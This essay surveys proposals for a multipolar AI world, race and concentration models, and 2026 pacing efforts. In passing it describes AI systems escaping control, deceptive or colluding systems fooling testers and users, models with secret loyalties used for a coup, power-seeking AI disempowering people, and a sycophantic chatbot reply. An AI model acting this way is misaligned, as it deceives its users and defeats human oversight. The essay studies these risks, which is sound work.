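# Technologies and institutions for a decentralised, multipolar AI world

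## What a multipolar AI world means, and which technologies are proposed for it

A multipolar AI world is one in which several AI systems, or the people and organisations that own them, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. The opposite is a unipolar world, where a single system, or a single body controlling it, can overrule all the others. Researchers call the extreme case a singleton. Many scenarios for advanced AI end close to that extreme, either because a government takes over the leading laboratories or because one system escapes control and surpasses all others. Some researchers would prefer power over AI to be spread widely, and they have proposed technologies and institutions that might spread it.

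The philosopher Nick Bostrom established these terms in his work on the singleton and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, has since used them to frame a list of technologies for a multipolar world. Her post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions the Stargate data-centre programme and the Trump administration's reversal of Biden-era safety policies, so she wrote it in 2025 at the earliest. She claims that too few people have examined a multipolar world, not that it is more likely or necessarily better. She wants people to build what she calls "technology seeds", working prototypes that could grow into parts of a safe multipolar world.

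### Between one system and many

Duettmann treats unipolar and multipolar as the ends of a spectrum. At one end, a single superintelligent system under one global authority keeps the peace through surveillance and enforcement. At the other, AI agents, humans and human–AI hybrids cooperate through shared protocols, institutions and norms, with nobody in charge. Her intermediate cases include a few governments each running a nationalised AI project, or a broad range of companies, nonprofits and public-interest groups working together on shared projects.

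Counting AI systems and counting their owners can give different answers about whether a world is multipolar. Suppose a billion people each have a personal AI assistant, but one company supplies all the assistants and can alter them at will. That world is unipolar, because the company can overrule everybody. An arrangement in which ten countries jointly govern one large model may well be multipolar, depending on the voting rules. The answer also depends on whose position is considered. Three rival national projects make a multipolar world for governments, but something close to a unipolar one for a citizen of any of the three countries.

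Duettmann points to three existing bodies of thought on how a multipolar AI world would work from day to day. Comprehensive AI Services treats advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, each delivering one kind of result with bounded time and resources. Services can also create new services, so the collection could become generally capable, and could even automate AI research, without anyone building a single superintelligent agent. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and how they might collude or deceive instead. Gaming the Future proposes extending the rights, contracts, norms and computer security that humans already use to deal with one another, so that they also cover AI systems very unlike humans.

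The last of these rests on the hope that AI will greatly increase the gains from cooperation. If it does, Duettmann expects more deals to look attractive for their absolute benefits, even to a party that gains little relative advantage from them. That seems right for most commerce, but less clearly so for states, which often care about their relative position and may reject a deal that enriches a rival more. People also disagree about whether a multipolar world would be safer. Critics fear it would contain many possible attackers, while defenders fear that without it one set of values could be locked in permanently.

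### Models, weights and the frontier

The AI models discussed here consist mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion of them. Training sets the weights by feeding the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly making small adjustments to improve its predictions. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips. Running a model means calculating an output from an input with the weights held fixed. A single run costs very little compared with training, but a company with hundreds of millions of users pays for a great many runs.

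Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. Its estimate for V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is about 9.7 × 10²⁴. The two models have nearly the same score (150.0 and 149.7) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, so FLOP is only a rough guide to how capable a model is.

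Whoever holds the weights can run the model, modify it and decide who else may use it. Most leading developers sell access to their models over the internet but keep the weights private, and such models are called closed. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, sometimes under a licence that restricts certain uses. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in any model and its appearing in an open-weight model, or in a model that runs on hardware people can keep at home or in an office.

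In November 2026 the frontier consists mainly of models from three American companies. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November. Alibaba added Qwen4-Max. All of these models are closed. Anthropic also has a version of Fable with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5.2. Because Anthropic controls the weights, it alone decides who may use this version, and it restricts access to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to enterprise customers of its security product.

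The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's account of its own experiment, in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype operating system. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

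Which company is ahead depends on the benchmark. In *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) reports that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are tied at about 174 on Epoch's index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place on a rival index from Artificial Analysis with a score of 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law.

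The lead also changes quickly. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The lead kept changing after that count. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra first at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and by late November the tie at 174 had replaced that order.

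The figure of 17 needs some caution, because some of the recorded changes of lead may be ties. In Epoch's mid-year table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, but the uncertainty range around each score is more than eleven points wide, so the gap could easily be noise. Still, it seems safe to conclude that no model since GPT-4 has stayed clearly ahead for long.

This makes the present world roughly multipolar among a few American companies, but less so among countries. Epoch AI found, in a comparison with data up to at least December 2025, that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. These rankings also leave out unreleased models, so a company could be further ahead than any public table shows. Parekh reads from OpenAI's own chart that an unreleased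 internal model predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra does (a score of about 0.73 against 0.76, where lower is better).

### The proposed technologies

Duettmann sorts her ten seeds into three groups: security and computing, human sense-making and cooperation, and neurotechnology. The table lists them, followed by three proposals from other sources that are relevant to the same aim.

| Group | Technology | What it is | What it is meant to contribute |
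|---|---|---|---|
| Security and computing | Isolation of components | Software made of walled-off parts, each with only the access its task requires | A break-in at one part stays in that part |
| | Wider red-teaming | Many outsiders, human and AI, hunting for flaws and reporting them responsibly | Repairs for flaws that a developer's own testers miss |
| | Privacy tools | Cryptography for proving or calculating things without exposing the underlying data | Protection against automated mass surveillance |
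| Sense-making and cooperation | AI fiduciaries | Personal AI systems that search for deals, negotiate and commit on their owner's behalf | Cooperation without a central broker |
| | Encrypted AI | Models that stay encrypted while other parties train or use them | Joint projects in which nobody hands over data or models |
| | Specialised research AI | Tools that excel in one scientific field and work alongside human experts | Capability spread over many narrow systems |
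| | Automated forecasting | AI systems that make predictions and update them around the clock | Early warning from many competing forecasters |
| Neurotechnology | NeuroAI | Brain recordings and brain science as a guide for training and checking AI | AI closer to human judgement |
| | Brain-computer interfaces | Devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it | A smaller gap between human and machine cognition |
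| | Whole brain emulation | A working computer model of a brain | Human-like minds as a counterweight to artificial ones |
| Proposals from elsewhere | Decentralised training | Training one model over the internet on machines with many different owners | Large models without one giant data centre |
| | Open-weight models | Models that anyone may download and run | Access that no single company can withdraw |
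| | Shared institutions | Cooperatives, public bodies or consortia that own AI infrastructure together | Control that several parties hold jointly |

Various advocates support the proposals in the last three rows. Supporters of decentralised training point out that a few organisations own most of the computing power needed for large models, while useful data and smaller stocks of machines are spread among many. The Linux Foundation's *Decentralized AI* argues more broadly for open and decentralised systems. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review proposes a "solidarity stack", in which workers, communities, cooperatives and public institutions own every layer of AI infrastructure. Duettmann discusses open models as a factor in which world comes about, rather than as a seed. She leaves open whether they spread influence or mainly strengthen powers that are already dominant, such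 as the United States.

Most of the technologies in Duettmann's security group are meant to protect against attack, since a world with many capable AI systems contains many possible intruders. The cooperation group addresses the multipolar trap, in which parties pursuing their own interests all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The usual remedy is an authority that can compel everyone. Duettmann instead proposes lowering the costs of voluntary agreement. She suggests that AI representatives could reduce the costs of finding a partner, bargaining and enforcing a deal. They would search constantly, negotiate with other people's representatives, and open some of their code to inspection so that each side could test beforehand whether the other would keep its word. If that worked among thousands of parties, a central broker would have less to do. So far this is an argument about costs,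 and easier negotiation does not by itself help a group in which one member gains from holding out.

She concedes that the neurotechnology group is possibly the most speculative. It is on the list because a variety of enhanced or emulated minds might, in the long run, limit the concentration of intelligence in one system.

Foresight funds this work with grants of $3 million to $5 million a year, plus a $1 million prize for low-fidelity brain emulation, a shortcut that models a brain from recordings of behaviour and neural activity without mapping every connection. By comparison, Anthropic alone has commitments of about $895 billion for computing power, on Parekh's figures. Those commitments presumably run over many years, but the yearly amount would still be far larger than Foresight's funding.

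### Other lists of the same kind

Duettmann says that the Future of Life Institute, the research organisation Forethought and the writer Joe Carlsmith have independently proposed seeds that partly overlap with hers. Forethought's proposals are under the heading "AI tools for existential security".

The Foresight Institute's *Tech Tree for Secure Multipolar AI* is similar to Duettmann's list but more detailed. It has five goals: a cooperative AI ecosystem, privacy-preserving collaboration, secure and robust AI, transparent and verifiable AI, and aligned AI agents (aligned meaning that they reliably act as their users intend). For each goal, it lists the technical capabilities needed, the open problems blocking each capability, and possible solutions to each problem, along with groups working on them. Privacy-preserving collaboration, for instance, includes federated learning, in which participants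 train a shared model while their data stay where they are. One of the open problems is that AI systems that learn alongside each other can drift into selfish or unstable behaviour and never settle into cooperation.

A reader who commented on the announcement asked Foresight what would stop someone from running a powerful AI outside this cooperative system. Doing so takes less hardware as algorithms improve. The tree's five goals describe what cooperating parties need, and none of them directly addresses a party that declines to cooperate.

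The Foresight Institute has also published two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who built them from expert interviews and rounds of written feedback. In one, AI tools are powerful but controllable, with limited agency. The other is based on d/acc (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration), an idea associated with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Petrini and Erkers intend the scenarios as plausible under stated conditions, not as forecasts.

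The most recent survey comes from outside Foresight. In October 2026 Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a layer-by-layer map of what people are building. They drew on 36 interviews with builders and researchers, on nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, and on three case studies by the organisations concerned: OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, the Ethereum Foundation, and Civic AI. They report four findings:

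- Concentration need not be the endpoint of AI development.
- The alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier.
- Chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, while working systems exist everywhere else.
- Most of the alternatives sit outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

The third finding is the most informative because it shows where the gaps are. But a working system may have fifty users or fifty million, and builders who describe their own projects are unlikely to emphasise the difference. The second finding is convincing for a hospital or a town council that needs a dependable tool, but it is harder to reconcile with multipolarity as defined above, which requires comparable power. If having the most capable models turns out to decide military or economic contests, many weaker systems that work well would not prevent one owner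 from overruling the rest.

Some of the agreement among these lists reflects a small circle of people, which makes it weaker evidence that they have found the right technologies. Petrini built the tech tree and co-wrote the scenarios, and the Future of Life Institute, one of Duettmann's independent proposers, paid for the tree's final version. Duettmann's example of encrypted training comes from Andrew Trask of OpenMined, who also contributed to the d/acc scenario. OpenMined also appears in the tech tree and in the Decentralization Research Center's map.

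### Four tests for a technology seed

Even a prototype that works perfectly may not change how power is distributed. Four questions help to show how far a technology has come: does it work at the scale needed, what does it cost compared with the centralised option, who has a reason to adopt it, and would a dominant actor gain just as much from it?

These technologies need to work at different scales. An AI fiduciary has to handle only one person's affairs, whereas decentralised training has to approach the scale of the largest runs, which use 10²⁵ FLOP or more, to produce frontier models. Duettmann acknowledges that homomorphic encryption, which allows encrypted AI to calculate on data without decrypting it, is not currently ready for large AI operations.

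Cost matters because almost every seed competes with a simpler product from a large company. Duettmann acknowledges that many privacy tools are much harder and more expensive to use than ordinary ones. A technique that doubles the cost may still find buyers, but one that multiplies it a thousandfold will find them only where nothing else is allowed. Duettmann suggests starting there, since the law keeps AI systems without privacy protection away from some medical and financial data.

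That also gives hospitals and banks a reason to adopt, which is missing in other cases. Duettmann wants the US government to require the National Security Agency to disclose the software flaws it has found or bought, so that companies can repair them. The agency can't use a flaw to gather intelligence once everyone has repaired it, so it has little reason to disclose flaws voluntarily, and the proposal depends on someone forcing it to.

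Enthusiasts most easily overlook the test about dominant actors. Well-isolated software protects the largest AI company's data centres as well as it protects a small clinic. Better automated forecasting helps whoever can afford to run the most forecasters. Encrypted collaboration seems to favour less dominant actors, because organisations that each hold a little data need it more than a company that already holds a lot. Automated bug-hunting can help both the public and dominant actors. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Every Firefox user is safer once Mozilla, the browser's developer, repairs them, but OpenAI decides which security customers may use the model.

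## Arguments about whether AI power will concentrate and whether it should

Duettmann's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* says unipolar scenarios get so much attention because people think they are both more likely and safer. Someone can hold either belief without the other. They might expect one system to dominate and dread it, or want a single well-run authority but doubt that anyone will create one.

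### Would one system pull ahead?

Economies of scale are one reason to expect AI power to concentrate. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. He adds that universities, which produced many of the breakthroughs behind these models, can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems. Once a company has trained a model, serving each extra customer costs it little, so the company with the most customers has the most money for the next training run.

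That points to a small number of developers, but not necessarily to one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) offers a simple test. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people.) If revenue is more than double the cost of training, two companies can split the market and both cover their costs. Suppose training costs $10 billion and the market is worth $25 billion. Two companies would take $12.5 billion each and cover their costs, while a third would reduce each share to $8.3 billion, below cost. The test assumes that competition leaves total revenue unchanged. A second company usually pushes prices down, so the market may support fewer developers than the arithmetic suggests, although antitrust law favours having more.

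A stronger reason to expect a single winner is that AI could speed up AI research, with each improved system better at producing the next. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether this could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, a project that is a few months ahead finishes before its rivals start. If this takes decades, several projects advance together. If it takes months or years, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible. He notes that the United States did not use its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs to take over the world, but argues that an AI system might lack the doubts and internal disagreements that hold human governments back.

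Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, defended the single-winner view in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build cities. He argued that a small improvement in design might therefore produce an enormous gain in ability, and that an AI that could redesign itself would also have a feedback loop that neither evolution nor human science had.

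Hanson replied that growth has sped up before without producing a single ruler. Farming and industry each made the whole economy grow many times faster, and the gains spread because people copied, traded and moved. He thought that most capability comes from a large stock of small innovations, and that no team invents more than a fraction of them. A project that made everything itself would fall behind one that bought from a thousand specialists. (Comprehensive AI Services extends this idea to AI systems themselves.)

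Developments since 2008 partly support each view. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, as Hanson would expect. But the leading systems are general models, each trained by one company in a single enormous run, which is less like his marketplace of specialised parts.

A recent version of Hanson's reply, published on the law and national security website Lawfare, is that AI knowledge leaks. Rivals copy it, reverse-engineer it and distil it (train a new model on an existing model's outputs), so racing ahead often helps competitors catch up. AI products also have few network effects, the advantage that a telephone system or social network gains from already having many users.

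The frequent changes of lead described in the previous section fit this account. But distillation requires access to the leader's outputs, and a leader can restrict that access. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a product's responses when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A company that kept its best model for internal research wouldn't need such a policy, because competitors would have no access to the model's outputs.

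### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose that a single number measures capability, and that a follower reaches each capability score L months after the leader. If capability doubles every d months, the leader's score is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. A four-month lag makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, which would mean a factor of about 3.4 with a four-month doubling time and 128 with a one-month doubling time.

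Accelerating progress can also open a capability gap between projects that follow the same path but start at different times. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a takeoff that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The baseline takeoff lasts 18 months, with the first half of the capability scale taking about 15 months and the second half only three. A laboratory that started three months late would be halfway up the scale when the leader finished. These figures are hypothetical and come largely from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

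The outcome depends on whether the lag stays the same in months while progress speeds up. AI can speed up copying as well as invention. If followers use it to reproduce each advance in one month instead of four, then monthly doubling gives the leader a factor of 2 again. If the acceleration comes from a research system the leader keeps private, followers continue at the old, slower pace and the gap grows beyond the factor of 16. Yudkowsky's position requires most of the speed-up to stay inside one project, while Hanson's requires most of it to spread to others.

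A second assumption is that a lead in capability quickly brings material power. A score sixteen times as high on some scale of capability need not bring control of factories, armies or electricity supplies. Turning research ability into those things takes time, which opponents might use to respond.

Forethought also suggests that governments could use regulation to limit how far ahead the leading project gets. They could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also require it to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective FLOP (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) of its best one. Forethought thinks that such measures, implemented well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely. But a government would have to impose them while it could still make the leader comply.

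### The case against a single controller

The strongest argument for spreading power is that it makes mistakes easier to correct. Nobody knows which values or institutions would suit an age of very capable AI, so any arrangement will probably be wrong in important ways. When several parties hold comparable power, one can notice another's error, criticise it or do better. Under a singleton, correction has to come from inside the organisation that made the mistake. If that organisation also controls the AI systems that enforce its rules, the mistake could last indefinitely, a danger known as value lock-in.

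Concentrated power could also make mistakes more likely. Duettmann argues that an organisation with ultimate power invites intense internal competition, which ruthless people tend to win. All of its capability also sits in one place, so a single theft or accident could be catastrophic. She expects such an organisation to put fewer resources into testing than a whole ecosystem would, so a deceptive AI system would have fewer people to fool. Konwinski similarly argues that research made medicine and aviation safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find errors.

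The transition to a single authority might be dangerous even if that authority would be benign. Several countries now have nuclear weapons. Duettmann suggests that if one of them appeared close to permanent superiority over the rest, its rivals might attack while they still could, even if the threat was not real.

Her appeal to history is weaker. She claims that unipolar government has gone together with totalitarianism and severe human rights abuses, but the regimes she means all had foreign rivals, and there has never been a world government to compare them with. Their record is alarming evidence of what unchecked rulers do to their own populations, but it cannot show how a global authority would behave without an external enemy.

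One reader of Duettmann's post argued that even if people could no longer defeat AI systems themselves, their support might still decide a conflict between two of them. The reader added that systems of unrelated design would be less likely to collude in deceiving their users, but conceded that having more systems raises the chance that one is badly aligned as well as the chance that one is well aligned.

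### One catastrophe among many actors

Defenders of concentration argue that a single AI project could cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing an engineered plague, even if a thousand others behaved well. If each of n actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their failures are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n.

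| Yearly chance per actor | 1 actor | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A hundred actors must each be about a hundred times safer than a single controller to produce the same total risk. Risk also adds up over time, so ten actors over ten years run the same risk as a hundred actors over one year. So even very careful actors eventually cause a catastrophe if there are enough of them and nobody can stop them.

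The calculation depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose a hundred companies build on the same base model, with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes all their products fail. The chance of at least one failure is then 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if the failures were independent, but no unaffected system remains to help afterwards. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more correlated. Similar technology therefore reduces the number of independent risks, but it may make each one greater.

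The risk per actor, p, could also change with the number of actors, n. If danger depends on the total computing power used for risky research, p might fall as n rises, so that ten small projects together are about as dangerous as one large project. This seems implausible for pathogen design, where anyone with a sufficiently capable tool could do the damage. The formula also treats the first failure as final. In a multipolar world, the other actors might contain an attack, and their chances of success depend on the offence-defence balance.

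A single controller could also fail, and its probability of failure may differ from p, the probability for an ordinary actor. One controller with a 10% chance of causing a disaster is as dangerous as ten independent actors with about a 1.05% chance each. Anyone who uses the formula to argue for a single controller therefore has to explain why that controller would be safe.

### How rivalry changes the risk

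*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

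In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Suppose every team has safety level s, and one of them cuts its level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e, so the expected benefit is εse/μ. But the team would have won without the cut with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds a risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The benefit and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), which is the equilibrium safety level unless it exceeds 1, in which case the equilibrium is full safety. With more teams, each has less to lose from cutting safety, because it is less likely to win without the cut.

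Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Most people would expect the risk to rise with more teams, as it usually does in this model. More surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

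*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, qualifies the result about information. It finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can lower the risk as well as raise it, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which many contestants compete to build the only AI that ever gets built, and everything depends on who builds it. Critics of multipolarity sometimes cite this model. It gives a good reason to worry about a crowded race towards a singleton, but it leaves open how dangerous many coexisting systems would be. It also suggests that making victory less decisive would lower the risk, since a loser who keeps a tolerable position has less enmity towards the winner.

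*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk, because firms put some of the extra into safety.

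Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of laboratories. In the baseline, the probability of catastrophe during takeoff is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% as an input from the AI Futures Project, and notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. The finding that more laboratories increase risk may deserve more confidence than the specific probabilities. Gan first assumed that if all laboratories moved at the same given speed, the total danger would not depend on how many there were. When he instead gave each laboratory a fixed danger of its own, some laboratories slowed down as the field grew, but total risk still rose in every case he calculated.

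### Losing control without a takeover

In these models, some developer causes an identifiable disaster. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described another possibility in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies adopt AI tools that automate management, and the fully automated companies outcompete the rest. They trade with each other in a self-contained web of production. Humans become less able to follow or redirect it, and the machines gradually use up resources that people need to live, such as drinking water and farmland. Every step makes commercial sense for the company that takes it, and no system ever seizes power.

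This is the most severe form of multipolar trap. One objection is that the owners of these companies do not want to die, and a loyal AI adviser would warn them. But an owner who slows down in response loses business to one who doesn't. Advice helps only if the owners can also make a binding agreement, which is why Duettmann emphasises AI representatives that could negotiate one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles instead, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to what people want. Losing influence over one institution can also weaken people's influence over others. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can lobby for laws that suit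 them, and a government that draws its revenue from those companies has less reason to refuse. People might keep the right to vote but have less and less influence over what governments do.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that humanity could lose power to many AI systems that never coordinate with each other and might even be rivals. The danger depends on how much power these systems hold in total against human wishes. A world can therefore be multipolar among AI systems while people have no say in it. Spreading power among AI systems helps human freedom only if those systems act for different people.

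Gradual disempowerment is better read as a warning about replacing people than as an argument for centralisation. A singleton would escape the competitive pressure in Critch's story, because it could stop an activity that harmed people. But the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* would still apply, since a single government that no longer needed its citizens would have just as little reason to serve them.

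A reader objected that nothing in the Foresight Institute's tech tree stops people who refuse to cooperate from building a dangerous system outside the scheme. One response on the Foresight Institute announcement came from the tree's own chatbot, after a participant asked it the question. A follow-up comment called its answer "kinda sycophantic". The reader also mentioned a second route, in which robots build a hidden chip factory. That would take longer than buying hardware, but the reader thought it put a sharp time limit on every plan of this type.

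A better reply is that someone who builds a dangerous system in secret would face many capable defenders, and that any scheme, unipolar or not, has to find hidden projects. This works against an outsider who needs years to gain strength, but not against one who needs only a single successful attack. Multipolar institutions would probably need a shared way to detect large concentrations of chips, and whoever operates it would hold a small amount of unipolar power.

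### One Western project or several

Proposals to merge Western AGI development into a single project make the choice between concentrating and dispersing AI power more practical. Forethought compares one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merging the Western AI projects would remove most of the racing between them, although teams inside one project can still compete. The effect on racing with China is less clear. Pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, but China might respond by merging its own projects. A large government project might also move slowly, which some people concerned about safety would welcome. Competition also has benefits, since it gives companies reasons to expose faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

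It is similarly unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer places to attack and could use the government's best protection. But it would attract more determined spies, and an organisation with enough people and buildings might be harder to protect than several smaller ones.

It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would face no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and it would have little reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also be closely tied to the US government. Forethought worries about a coup that uses AI systems with secret loyalties, which are systems covertly trained to serve particular people. With only one project, fewer independent experts could detect these loyalties. Rules could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but a project with enormous power might later ignore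 them.

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising AI development in one project would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses it would be net bad because it would concentrate power. It puts the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. A reader who thought the risk was 50%, and that merging projects would reduce it substantially, could accept most of the analysis and still favour one project. Forethought also thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the arrangements. Its later *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it presents as unfinished work, examines a project run jointly by several governments.

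### The 2026 proposals to pace the frontier

Pacing would let several developers continue but limit how fast they advance AI capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) summarises how the idea became prominent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. An open letter with over 1,300 signatures from computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics including Cory Doctorow warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

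Fudenberg and Koh ask when two selfish firms would pace themselves without a government. In their model a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm goes above it. Profits rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's, but a disaster ends them for both. Their result depends on the size of the risk:

- At low risk, both firms racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing is not.
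- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- At high risk, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing does not.

The middle case is the most relevant to public declarations like those of September 2026, because a credible statement could move both firms from one equilibrium to the other. But such statements have to be checkable. Pacing becomes harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, since it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when risk is high, each firm would stop if and only if its rival stopped, and that they end up in a war of attrition when neither can observe the other well.

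This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model information increased the danger. The results differ because teams in that model choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, and each can respond if it sees the other speed up. This is more realistic, since real developers adjust constantly, and it favours openness about unreleased models.

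Gan calculates how strongly competition discourages AI laboratories from slowing down. A month's delay reduces the danger by giving safety research longer to catch up. Under a common rule, three laboratories would accept an extra month if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. If they were racing, each would accept it only for a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from the same discounting, 0.5 from danger that falls on the other laboratories, and 7.5 from the lower odds of winning the commercial prize. In this calculation, racing laboratories finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under a common rule takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

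If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they give to capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about unilateral commitments. In their model, according to UChicago News, rivals should slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small enough relative to what each laboratory keeps anyway.

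On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan estimates that, without a speed limit, raising every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power would reduce the risk from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories would use some of the added safety to race faster. Under a common rule on speed, the same effort would bring the risk to about 4%.

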